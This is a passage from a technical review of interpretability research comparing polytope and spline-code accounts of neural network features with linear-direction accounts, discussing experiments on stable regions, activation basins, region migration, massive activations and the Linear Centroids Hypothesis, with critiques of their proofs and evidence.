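The paper contains an answer to this. Black and colleagues argue that even with a complete list of a layer's feature directions, we would not know what the next layer does with them. Each combination of active features produces different interference, and so pushes a different set of neurons above threshold. In the pentagon from the toy models, for example, the false reading for an absent feature is twice as large when both its neighbours are present as when only one is. With a dictionary of 10,000 directions, of which 20 are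 active at a time, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ combinations. Nobody can work through them all in advance, so one usually has to run the network to find out what a particular combination does.

Black and colleagues concede that this problem goes away if interference is negligible for real inputs. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often real inputs cause enough interference to switch the wrong neurons on. If they rarely do, a list of directions and a description of each nonlinear step should suffice, but if they often do, the effect of a direction depends on what else is active.

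A further objection is that ordinary calculus could replace polytopes. One can treat each layer as a function of the input and measure how much its response changes between two points, without counting boundaries. This works equally well for smooth activation functions. The authors replied that probabilistic spline codes extend their approach to such functions, and that the effect of scaling is unsurprising from several points of view. The objection also defined a feature as the inputs that drive some combination of neurons close to its maximum. The authors rejected this definition because a direction might mean something different at lower values than at its highest.

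Their reply leaves much of the objection unanswered. The argument depends on how much the affine map changes, and comparing two Jacobians measures this directly. Counting boundaries gives every neuron the same weight, however little its switching affects the output. Spline codes do record the route an activation takes through several layers, which a comparison of Jacobians does not, and researchers can sort and cluster these records.

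### Splitting an activation into parts

A good description of a network should break an activation into parts that can be recombined. Suppose a photograph shows a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, one can take the vector for "sunny day" from other photographs and add it to the vector for "duck". Grouping polytopes instead puts the photograph in a group of sunny duck pictures, and that label doesn't relate it to sunny pictures of other things.

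The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of properties. Thirty independent yes-or-no properties need 30 directions, but they can combine in more than a billion ways, and each combination could need its own group. Black and colleagues make the same point by comparing N clusters of activations to a dictionary of N directions in which only one entry can be active at a time. They agreed in discussion that a small region with "one meaning" could stand for a combination of features, and that clustering would not separate those features.

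Black and colleagues argue that giving each combination of features its own cluster makes some sense if every combination interacts with the thresholds in its own way, because each then behaves like a separate feature. But they expect these interactions to have a structure that researchers could learn, and clustering does not reveal it.

They propose looking for directions in the spline codes themselves. A researcher would collect the codes for many inputs and search for a dictionary of patterns, several of which could be present in one code. "Sunny day" might correspond to one set of neurons that tend to be on or off together, and "duck" to another. Because a code can cover several layers, each pattern would describe part of a route through the network, and it would depend on the size of the activations as well as their direction. If no two patterns shared a neuron, a researcher could understand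 the network by adding up the patterns' contributions.

The difficulty is that the patterns almost certainly interact. Suppose "sunny day" and "duck" each contribute 0.6 to a neuron with a bias of −1. The neuron's total input, including the bias, is −0.4 when only one pattern is present and 0.2 when both are, so it switches on only for the pair. Its digit is 0 in the code for each pattern and 1 in the code for the pair, so adding the two separate codes cannot produce the combined one. Another neuron might switch on for a duck but not for a duck in sunlight. Most conceivable codes also belong to no polytope, so a code assembled from two patterns might describe a state that the network cannot reach. The authors expected such interactions and said that they did not yet know how to get around them.

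### Where the authors went next

Two of the authors have since taken different positions on the same questions. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that features inside networks are mostly linear. His evidence is circumstantial: the logit lens works, people can merge models by averaging their weights, and removing a linear subspace can often erase a concept. He put the linear share at about 90%, a figure he called completely uncalibrated. He accepts that the network as a whole is nonlinear. In his view, one nonlinear function maps the input into an internal space where adding and scaling work as expected, and another maps the result to the output. He also allows that people may fail to notice nonlinear features.

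Millidge's position is compatible with the weak version of the polytope account, but it makes polytopes much less important. If adding and scaling directions mostly works, directions must keep their meaning over wide ranges.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, describes the field's turn to sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. He contributed to this work from 2022. Unlike clustering, these methods can split an activation into several parts. He also came to think that polytope descriptions were much too long, even if they captured the nonlinear structure more accurately. By 2025 he was dissatisfied with sparse dictionary learning as well, partly because the field still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and no explanation of why features are arranged geometrically as they are.

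Sharkey now favours parameter decomposition, which divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components. Each should be simple and carry out one mechanism, and the network should need as few components as possible on any given input. A feature is then whatever property of an input activates a particular mechanism. On this view, computation is more basic than representation, and features lie where they do in activation space because the network has to apply certain mechanisms there.

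Parameter decomposition retains part of the polytope account. A neuron below its threshold has no effect on the output, so for that input one can delete the weights leading into it. A spline code records whether each neuron is in this state. Parameter decomposition is meant to find larger pieces of the network that several inputs can share. Because more than one piece can be active at once, the method is also a new attempt at the decomposition problem.

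Sharkey works on the method at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The first version was too sensitive to its settings and required too much computation to scale. Goodfire reports that the method's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, recovered all five features of a toy model of superposition, with one component for each. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Goodfire presents a more recent version that splits up the weights of a language model.

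### Three predictions

Black and colleagues make three predictions based on their account. First, they predict that a polysemantic direction, one that responds to several unrelated things, will overlap with several regions that each have a single meaning. A direction overlaps with a region if the activations in that region have a nonzero dot product with the direction. For instance, a direction that responds to dog noses and metal poles should pass through or near a dog-nose region and a separate metal-pole region.

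This prediction would come true in any network that places similar inputs close together. A stricter test would reduce each activation to a single number, its position along the polysemantic direction. If those numbers fell into separate clusters, each with its own clear meaning, that would be surprising and much stronger evidence.

They also predict that polytope boundaries reflect boundaries in meaning. A line between the activations of two images should cross more boundaries per unit of distance when the images come from different classes than when they come from the same class. The measure is density rather than a total count because activations from different classes tend to be further apart, so the line between them would cross more boundaries anyway. The difference should be clearer in later layers, which represent features such as fur and dog faces. Two pictures of dogs share these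 features even though they may have few lines and curves in common.

Black and colleagues give two reasons to expect polytope boundaries to lie between features. First, if thresholds suppress interference, boundaries should lie between overlapping feature directions. Second, networks need to fold their activation space to separate classes that no single flat cut can divide. Suppose one class has activations at −1 and 1 on a line, and another has activations at 0. ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5) gives 0.5 for the first class and 0 for the second, and its boundaries, at −0.5 and 0.5, fall between the classes. But the absolute value, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), separates them just as well, and its only boundary runs through the middle of the second class. Folding is therefore a reason to expect boundaries near the classes, but not always between them.

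The remaining prediction is that, as one scales an activation up or down, the class the network predicts should tend to change where the activation passes through a region dense with boundaries. Neither the direction view nor superposition predicts where such changes should occur, so this prediction best distinguishes the polytope account from them. If it holds, researchers could find the range over which a direction keeps its meaning by measuring boundary density. Changes of class in regions with few boundaries would be evidence against the prediction, although biases could cause some of these changes without any change in the affine map.

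## Experiments on polytopes and meaning

Black and colleagues tested their three predictions in 2022 on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. They concluded that the evidence supported the predictions about polysemantic directions and class boundaries but only partly supported the one about scaling. Both models are small and old by current standards. Researchers have since turned to newer language models and mostly measure how the output changes instead of counting boundaries.

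### Clusters with a single meaning

To look for regions with a single meaning, Black and colleagues collected activations and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clumps of points and leaves isolated points ungrouped. Each point was the list of channel values at one position in an image for InceptionV1, and the list of all neuron values in one MLP layer at one token for GPT-2 small. They then looked at the images or passages in each cluster and judged that, in most clusters, these had something in common. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, some clusters each contained one type of animal. Later layers of GPT-2 small had clusters for strings of DNA letters and for particular emotional states.

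Black and colleagues got similar results when they clustered spline codes by the number of digits in which the codes differ. In early layers of GPT-2 small, one cluster contained "http" and "https", and in later layers another contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Codes covering the last few layers produced clusters for decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables. Some clusters were harder to name. They labelled one as words followed by commas, then added "or conjunctive pronouns?"

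They found this mildly surprising, because a code records only whether each neuron is on. But the code also confines the activation to a small region with many walls, so it preserves much of the information about size. *The Sign Code* (2026) makes the stronger claim that on/off patterns are enough to carry a network's information and that they dominate its behaviour when researchers intervene. It extends this claim to smooth activation functions, which have no exact polytopes.

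*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports a small test of the same idea in layer 11 of a transformer. The test used eight neurons to predict whether a token was in the quarter of tokens for which the MLP's nonlinearity mattered most. The neurons' on/off states gave 79.2% accuracy and their exact values gave 78.8%, so reducing the values to ones and zeros did not reduce accuracy, though the exact values held extra information about how much the nonlinearity mattered. However, if a quarter of the test tokens belonged to that group, always answering "no" would score 75%, only slightly below either result.

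These experiments do not carry out the stricter test of the first prediction. As the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out, clustering whole activations does not show that one ambiguous direction splits into meaningful ranges. Suppose dog noses score between 2 and 5 along some direction, and metal poles score between 3 and 6. Clustering can easily separate the two groups because they differ along many other directions, but a score of 4 along this one could mean either.

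Another of the 2022 experiments supported directions. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, Black and colleagues looked for directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates every activation as a sum of a few shared directions and allows no subtraction. They extracted 64 directions and compared each one with the activations already clustered by spline code. If a direction changed its meaning from polytope to polytope, the activations closest to it should have come from clusters with unrelated meanings. Instead, most of the 64 directions had a single meaning. The same procedure also found such directions in InceptionV1.

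This is evidence against the strong version of the polytope account, in which no direction has a stable meaning. Black and colleagues accept that some directions are coherent across all the polytopes in a layer.

The test has limits too. The plots show only the activations most similar to each direction, and a direction that looks simple there can mean something else at lower values. Black and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT that warned of this. The factorization also favours directions that account for a lot of the variation in a layer, and 64 directions is a small number for 3,072 neurons. Rare features, which are the most likely to be in superposition, may behave differently.

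### Boundaries between classes

To measure boundary density in InceptionV1, Black and colleagues took pairs of images, counted the digits in which their spline codes differed, and divided by the distance between their activations. The density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally spread out, gave t = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. In an untrained network, pairs from the same class did not have a lower density, so the difference comes from training.

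A p-value this small means chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference, but it does not measure how large the difference is. Black and colleagues call the difference small, and the vertical axis of their graph starts at 80% of the average density.

Geometry could also explain some of the difference. Suppose all boundaries pass through the origin at random angles, and two activations both have length 1. If the activations are 60° apart, the distance between them is 1 and a third of the boundaries separate them. At 90°, the distance is 1.41 and half of the boundaries separate them. The density is 6% higher for the wider pair, even though these boundaries have nothing to do with meaning. Activations from different classes tend to be further apart, so dividing by distance may not remove the whole effect of distance. Comparing with the untrained network would not reveal this problem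 if random weights leave images of the same class no closer together than other images. A better control would be to compare pairs at equal distances.

Black and colleagues also moved step by step from the activation for one image to that for an image of another class. At each step they sampled 150 random points nearby to estimate the local density. The path ran through several other classes, and density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often. They describe this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative. Activations in the middle of such a path can be unlike any that a real image produces, so the peak may reflect unusual activations more than changes of meaning.

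### Scaling an activation up and down

The scaling experiment tested whether the predicted class changes where boundaries are dense. As Black and colleagues shrank an activation from an early layer of InceptionV1 towards the origin, boundary density peaked about halfway. They found this peak in every direction they tried, so they describe a "shell" of densely packed boundaries around the origin. When they scaled an activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed many times, for instance from cougar to cheetah.

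Boundaries thin out far from the origin because each neuron switches only a limited number of times as we multiply an activation x by a growing factor t. In a neuron that takes the activation as direct input, the sum is t(w·x) + b, which is zero at most once. When the bias is half the size of w·x and has the opposite sign, the neuron switches at t = 0.5, halfway between x and the origin. Neurons in later layers can switch several times, but beyond some value of t no neuron in a ReLU network switches again. Each class score is then a straight line in t, and biases alone can still change which score is highest, even far from the origin with no boundary nearby.

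These results contradict the prediction for growing activations. Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Even this conclusion is doubtful, because they found the same peak when they scaled random noise. The boundaries form a shell around the origin in every direction, meaningful or not, so they provide little evidence about the range of any particular feature.

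The untrained network had no shell, but it is a weak control. Its predicted class never changed, which Black and colleagues thought might be due to a quirk of their version of InceptionV1 that they had not investigated. Zero biases could also be the cause. Many networks start training with zero biases, and scaling cannot switch a ReLU on or off in such a network, so there would be no shell. The comparison would then show that training adds biases, but not that it places boundaries where meanings change.

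### Stable regions in language models

A boundary matters to meaning only if crossing it changes what the network does. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured the output directly. They took two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of each. If these activations are A and B, they ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with

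A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each step they measured how far the final residual stream had moved from its original position, as a share of the total movement at α = 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a". As α rose, the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. The difference between the two predicted words' scores followed a similar curve. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts lie in the same one.

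They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. For OLMo-7B they also coloured a two-dimensional slice through three activations by which of the three outputs each point produced. The slice began as a smooth blend and separated during training into blocks of solid colour with increasingly sharp edges.

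To compare these regions with polytopes, they counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had different signs at the two ends of each path. On most paths, hundreds or thousands did, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary. This suggests that a single meaning can cover a huge number of polytopes, since the output should have changed many times along each path if every polytope had its own meaning. Black and colleagues assumed the same when they defined a feature as a group of polytopes.

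Janiak and colleagues call their count a weak lower bound, because it leaves out every earlier layer and any gate that switches and then switches back. The count also compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where along the path the gates switch. Gates in the last layer read a residual stream that earlier layers have already processed, so many of them may switch together at the jump. Most last-layer boundaries would then lie between stable regions, with few inside them, which would fit the prediction that boundaries are dense where meaning changes. Counting the switches at each of the 50 steps would show whether they cluster at the jump.

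Stable regions are still very likely to be larger than polytopes. The 23 layers after the first contain about 112,000 gates, and each flat stretch covers a good part of the distance between two unrelated prompts, so at least one gate very likely switches along it.

These gates are also soft, so one that moves from slightly below zero to slightly above it hardly changes the output. Even with sharp ReLUs, switching may account for only a small part of a change in output. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) altered the weights of small networks trained on handwritten digits and separated the effects of neurons switching from the effects if every neuron kept its original slope. The nonlinear part of the response came mainly from interactions between the altered layers rather than from switching. This is only indirect evidence because they changed weights, not activations, but it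 is a reason not to use the number of switches to measure how much the output changes.

It is also unclear how much meaning these regions capture. Janiak and colleagues found that the pairs with the smoothest curves always ended in the same token, such as "the", even when the rest of the text had nothing in common. The pairs with the sharpest curves ended in different tokens. After only one layer, an activation may contain little beyond the current token. "Mist" and "dust" appear to share a region, so the regions cannot correspond one-to-one with tokens, but this does not show that each region corresponds to an idea. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest this is because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

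They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Plateaus and basins in newer models

In July 2026, Ma and Wolfinger still considered it unclear how the linear regions inside a language model relate to meaning. Other researchers have looked for stable regions by perturbing activations instead of using polytope boundaries.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat stretches, which they call activation plateaus, in six models. One was Gemma-2-9B, so the 2024 exception does not apply to every Gemma model. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the output began to change substantially. Some of the directions came from contrasts between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They tested whether a mixture of two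 such directions would end the plateau as easily as either one alone.

They summarised the answer in an exponent, p. If the network responds only to the overall size of a push, p is 2, and a mixture of directions works as well as a single one. A higher p means the network is more sensitive to single directions than to mixtures of them. On average, p was 2.42 for the contrast directions and 2.28 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, but only 2.03 for random directions. When they rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

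The effect is small. At p = 2.3, the median for the contrast directions, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single direction. But the measurements combine responses from 30 different starting texts, so these directions seem to be special in many parts of activation space. This is easier to explain if features are directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could have other causes. For instance, a model might pull unusual activations back towards the ones it normally produces, without using any direction that is consistent across the space. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

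In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin, which keeps its length constant, and measured how fast the output of several later layers changed. This speed depends on the Jacobian at each point, so the method compares local maps directly. The output changed slowly around activations from real text, in areas they call basins. Between two such activations there was usually a barrier where the output changed quickly.

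One experiment compared real activations with artificial ones that had the same average and the same correlations between coordinates. Pairs of artificial activations tended to share a basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Barriers therefore depend on where real text places its activations and are not a general property of the space.

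Some basins correspond to recognisable properties. In Llama, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three basins, and the English basin was the largest. In a Llama model trained to follow instructions, answers and refusals fell into separate basins along the direction associated with refusal. Moving only the first token of a response into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

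This may explain why a steering vector works at some strengths and not at others. Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese by adding a fixed vector, then tried adjusting the vector's length for each activation so that the result landed in the next basin. On web text they had not used for tuning, the model chose a Chinese token 74.8% of the time with the best fixed length and 77.9% with the adjusted length. The share of non-Chinese tokens fell from 8.2% to 6.6%.

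So the same direction worked for thousands of tokens, but the best distance to move along it varied. This is close to what the weak version of the polytope account predicts, except that basins set the limits instead of polytopes. But varying the distance was only slightly better than keeping it fixed, so ignoring the basins would make little difference for this feature.

### Training moves boundaries away from the data

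Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, describe a process that could create large regions around real inputs. They kept training networks long after test accuracy had levelled off. Eventually, the networks became robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail.

To follow the boundaries during training, Humayun and colleagues placed a small frame of points around an input, passed it through the network, and counted the neurons at each layer whose boundaries cut through the frame. The total, which they call local complexity, fell, rose and then fell again. Robustness appeared during the second fall, when boundaries moved away from the training data and became much denser near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call this movement region migration.

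Region migration supports the prediction that polytope boundaries reflect boundaries in meaning, at least when meaning refers to the class label. It also helps the direction view, because if few boundaries remain near real inputs, each input lies in a large area where the network is nearly a single affine map, and a direction can keep its effect throughout that area.

Other evidence also connects adversarial examples to boundaries. Black and colleagues had asked whether such examples work by crossing many boundaries at once, but did not test this. A dissertation, *Cracking open the black box*, found that the geometry of a network's polytopes contains signals that distinguish original images from adversarial ones. The theory is less developed. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) compares the local density of regions with how much a network's output varies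 across its input space, but describes developing a theory of how regions move during training as a major challenge even for shallow networks.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a cause for the migration. Large networks often develop massive activations, a few coordinates whose values are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These tend to appear in early layers and persist in the residual stream, where they act much like large fixed biases.

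A massive activation can keep a neuron far from its boundary. Suppose a neuron computes 0.5m + s, where m is the massive coordinate and s is the contribution of everything else. If m is 1, the neuron switches when s passes −0.5. If m is 100, s would have to reach −50, so the neuron stays on for any ordinary input. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough coordinate keeps an input at least any chosen distance from every boundary, provided the coordinate dominates the activation and every neuron's weight on it is large enough.

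They tested this by setting the largest activations to zero in three trained models and comparing the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random activations. They also attacked each model with small adversarial changes and recorded how often its prediction stayed the same.

| Model | Change | Local complexity | Predictions unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 47.6 | 39.8% |
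| | 4 largest zeroed | 62.0 | 21.9% |
| | 4 random zeroed | 47.2 | 38.8% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | none | 11.7 | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest zeroed | 43.1 | 2.0% |
| | 4 random zeroed | 11.6 | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | none | 2,483 | 6.6% |
| | 6 largest zeroed | 3,256 | 1.0% |
| | 6 random zeroed | 2,518 | 6.1% |

Zeroing the massive activations brought boundaries closer to the data in all three models, which is good evidence that these activations help keep boundaries away. Their link to robustness is less certain, because zeroing them also cut accuracy from 41% to 21% in Pythia and from 63% to 26% in the small GPT, and a badly damaged model may be less robust for other reasons. During the training of the larger Pythia 1.4B, massive activations grew at about the same time as local complexity fell and robustness improved. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect that migration happens earlier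 in this model than in small networks because its training set is so large.

Their proof leaves out attention and normalization. Normalization shrinks a massive activation to an ordinary size before it reaches the MLP, so the argument about distance does not apply directly. But it also shrinks everything else in the residual stream by the same factor, so a given change in the stream should still cross fewer boundaries.

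Even with its massive activations in place, Pythia 160M had about 2,500 boundaries passing through a small neighbourhood around a typical input. These boundaries are soft, and their number depends on the size of the neighbourhood. But if a direction keeps its meaning throughout such a neighbourhood, it keeps it across a very large number of polytopes.

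## Recent accounts that tie directions to regions

Three proposals from 2026 still treat features as directions, but make those directions depend on the region of activation space. One gets its regions from the affine maps that a network applies locally, another fits them to activations from real text, and the third uses the unembedding, which gives each output token its own region.

### Centroids of local maps

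The affine map of a polytope contains a large matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, summarise this matrix by adding up its rows. They call the result the centroid:

μ = Jᵀ1

Here J is the Jacobian and 1 is a column of ones, one for each output. The centroid has an entry for each input coordinate, so it is a point in the same space as the activations. The Linear Centroids Hypothesis is that features correspond to directions among these points rather than among the activations. To look for features, a researcher computes the centroid for each of many inputs and applies the usual probes or sparse autoencoders to the centroids.

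The two-neuron network has one output, so its Jacobian has one row, and the centroid is that row. All activations in a polytope share the same centroid, which is (1, −1) for code 10 and (−1, −3) for code 11. The centroid for code 10 lies inside its polytope, but the centroid for code 11 lies outside its polytope because its coordinates sum to −4 and code 11 requires a sum above 2.

The step from one centroid to the other is (−2, −2), which is perpendicular to the wall between the two polytopes. In general, the step across a wall is perpendicular to it, because switching a neuron on moves the centroid by the neuron's incoming weights times the sum of its outgoing weights. If the centroids of several neighbouring polytopes lie on one line, the walls between them must be parallel, as Walker and colleagues prove for a single layer. A feature in their sense is a stack of parallel walls in some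 layer. In the space of an earlier layer, the same stack can bend into a curved surface around a class of inputs.

The name "centroid" also comes from the geometry of a single layer. Each ReLU outputs the larger of zero and w·x + b, so the sum of all the outputs is the largest value that any code's affine formula gives at x. The polytope containing x is the one whose formula is largest there. With some algebra, this is the same as choosing the polytope for which

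‖x − μ‖² − r

is smallest, where r is a constant for each polytope, called its radius. Mathematicians call this division of space a power diagram.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the centroids and radii no longer reproduce the polytopes in a deeper network. The two-neuron network already has this problem, because its output subtracts one neuron from the other. The point (2.4, 1.2) has code 11, but the formula gives 11.2 for code 11 and 4.8 for code 10, so it assigns the point to the wrong polytope. For most networks, the centroid is best understood as a summary of the local map, not as a literal center.

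### Separation and use

The argument for centroids begins with a weakness of activations, which may differ clearly between two kinds of input even though the network never uses the difference. Walker and colleagues state this as a lemma about ReLU networks. They argue that a network can represent two sets of inputs as distinct features only if their activations at some layer are linearly separable, meaning that a hyperplane can divide them, but that separability does not guarantee that the network represents them this way.

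They are right that it is not sufficient, because a later layer with zero weights can erase any difference.

The proof that separability is necessary has a gap. According to the proof, the network must give the two sets different codes to treat them differently, so at least one neuron must be on for one set and off for the other. That neuron's hyperplane separates the sets. But several neurons together can give the sets different codes even when no single neuron is on for one set and off for the other.

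For example, let set A contain (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let set B contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). The points in A have codes 11 and 00, and the points in B have codes 10 and 01, so the sets share no code. Yet each neuron is on for one member of A and one member of B. No straight line separates the sets, either in the original plane or in the space of h₁ and h₂.

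A second layer can complete the classification:

p = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

q = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

y = p − 2q

The output y is 0 for both members of A and 1 for both members of B. No neuron in either layer is on for exactly one of the sets, but the activations (p, q) are still separable because y is a weighted sum of them and exceeds 0.5 only for B.

The lemma's conclusion therefore holds whenever a threshold on some output separates the two sets, since that output is an affine function of the last hidden layer. It doesn't depend on any single neuron. If the network had stopped after the first layer and output h₁ and h₂, the two sets would have had different outputs without being linearly separable anywhere in the network. Separability guarantees that a probe can work, but not that adding a direction will steer the network.

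Centroids can miss features that the network uses, because a feature shows up among them only if it changes the local map. In a linear classifier, the local map never changes, so every input has the same centroid. The same is true of the final step of any network, from the last hidden layer to the class scores. Starting from an earlier layer helps, since more neurons then lie between the activation and the output, but centroids still miss a feature that those neurons pass on without switching on or off.

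### What adding up the rows loses

Summing the rows of the Jacobian discards more information. If a neuron's outgoing weights sum to zero, switching it on changes the map but does not move the centroid.

This is a particular problem for classifiers. Suppose the scores for two classes are x and −x. The rows of the Jacobian are 1 and −1, so the centroid is always zero, even though the sign of x decides the class. Adding the same function of x to both scores changes the centroid but not the prediction. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. The centroid of such a classifier describes how the sum of the scores changes with the input, and the sum has no effect on the probabilities. Centroids can still be informative, because the neurons that affect the sum usually affect the differences too, but the connection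 is indirect.

In a transformer, the outputs of an MLP are coordinates of the residual stream, and rotating those coordinates would change the centroids without changing the model's behaviour. A further problem in GPT-2 is that LayerNorm subtracts the average of all the coordinates before rescaling them, so the sum of an MLP's outputs has no effect on later layers. One could avoid this by weighting the rows according to a quantity of interest, such as the difference between two tokens' scores, but the result would be an ordinary gradient.

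### Tests of the hypothesis

The best evidence for centroids comes from an experiment by Walker and colleagues on FashionMNIST, a dataset of pictures of clothes. They gave each image one of ten colours and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the class. They trained five networks at each of six levels of correlation, then trained linear probes to read the colour from either the activations entering each network's final two layers or the centroids of those layers.

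Probes could decode the colour from the activations at every level, even when it was random and so useless for the task, whereas they could decode it from the centroids only to the extent that it helped. A measure of use should behave as the centroids did, so they evidently capture something relevant despite the problem with softmax. But a probe on activations is a weak baseline, since it was never a test of use. Comparing the centroids with an intervention on the colour direction would be a harder test.

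The next test used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Walker and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations and centroids from its last MLP, using images from ten ImageNet classes. They allowed 8, 16, 32 or 64 dictionary entries to be active at a time. Entries from the centroid dictionaries predicted the class of new images better than entries from the activation dictionaries, and more of them were active on those images. The prediction result also held for a harder set of ten dog breeds.

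Walker and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with ones trained on DINOv3, a later model. Most directions from the DINOv2 centroid dictionary had a close match in the DINOv3 one. Many directions from the activation dictionary had a best match with a cosine of only about 0.4, which Walker and colleagues take as a sign that these directions are artefacts. But separately trained networks generally have no shared coordinates, so a low cosine between their directions is not evidence that either direction is an artefact. The high cosines for centroids also need an explanation before they can count as evidence of shared features.

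In GPT2-Large, Walker and colleagues looked for a neuron that Clement and Joseph had identified in 2023 as responsible for predicting the word "an". Their prompt described climbing an apple tree and ended just before "an apple". They sampled 256 points around the activation entering the MLP of layer 31, altered each neuron in turn, and measured how far the centroid moved relative to its length. The known neuron was at the 99.8th percentile, so about ten of the layer's 5,120 neurons scored as high or higher.

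The shortlist is useful, but the evidence is one neuron on one prompt, and the score is calculated without reference to "an". For a single MLP, deleting a neuron moves the centroid by the product of the neuron's slope, the length of its incoming weight vector and the sum of its outgoing weights. A neuron may therefore score high simply because it is on and has large weights. The score also depends on the sum of the outgoing weights, which LayerNorm removes in GPT-2.

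In a final experiment, Walker and colleagues trained probes at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B to separate likely from unlikely tokens in non-factual text, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes on centroids transferred better than probes on activations. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. Alternatively, true statements may tend to be more probable text, so a probe for likelihood would partly succeed on them without detecting truth. Extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for the activations, although for DINOv2 the difference was only about 12%.

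### Centroids during training

Earlier work used centroids to track a network's training. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) call a network centroid-aligned at an input if the centroid there is a multiple of the input. They measure alignment by the cosine between the two. In an aligned network, the local template resembles the input image.

They derive this from the stronger property that every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the input. Among piecewise affine networks with Jacobians of limited size and local maps with no constant term, the network that minimises the training loss has this property, because a template of fixed length responds most strongly to an input when it points in the same direction. They also prove that, among local maps of rank one with no constant term, a map with this property is the most robust to small changes.

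This suggests a way to speed up grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data improves long after it has learned its training data. Their method, GrokAlign, penalizes the size of the Jacobian. In a standard grokking experiment on handwritten digits, it reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps than the baseline with one common loss function, and 1.69 times fewer with another. It did not help a one-layer transformer learn modular addition. Walker and colleagues suggest that this network learns an algorithm instead of comparing inputs with templates. When they froze its embedding and unembedding matrices, which the algorithm relies on, GrokAlign did help.

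However, alignment may rise as a network learns even when the network should stay far from full alignment. In another of their experiments, each input had two informative coordinates of ±1 and 39,998 noise coordinates of ±0.05. Alignment rose as the network began to generalise and rose again as it became robust to changes in the noise. But most of the input's length comes from noise, so a network that used only the two informative coordinates would have a centroid with a cosine similarity of at most 0.14 to its input.

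Walker and colleagues also connect centroids to feature learning through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel stays nearly constant when a network only reweights the features it started with, and changes when the network learns new ones. They prove that, in a two-layer network with one output and no biases, the dot product of an input with its centroid changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of kernel values. From this they infer that a changing dot product indicates feature learning. But the dot product in such a network is the network's output, so the theorem is the usual equation for how an output changes during training. That equation also holds when the kernel is constant, so the dot product alone cannot show whether the network is learning new features.

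Alignment also depends on the data. In the later paper on sparse data, Walker and colleagues found less alignment when they added more altered copies of the training images, and more when they increased the network's capacity. A one-layer transformer also became more aligned as it learned modular arithmetic. They argue on theoretical grounds that aligned networks are the best solution when data is so sparse that a network can treat each example separately.

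Complete alignment would conflict with the Linear Centroids Hypothesis, because centroids can filter out unused properties only while alignment is incomplete. If every centroid were a positive multiple of its input, the centroids would separate almost everything the inputs separate, including a random colour that is useless for the task.

### Regions fitted to the data

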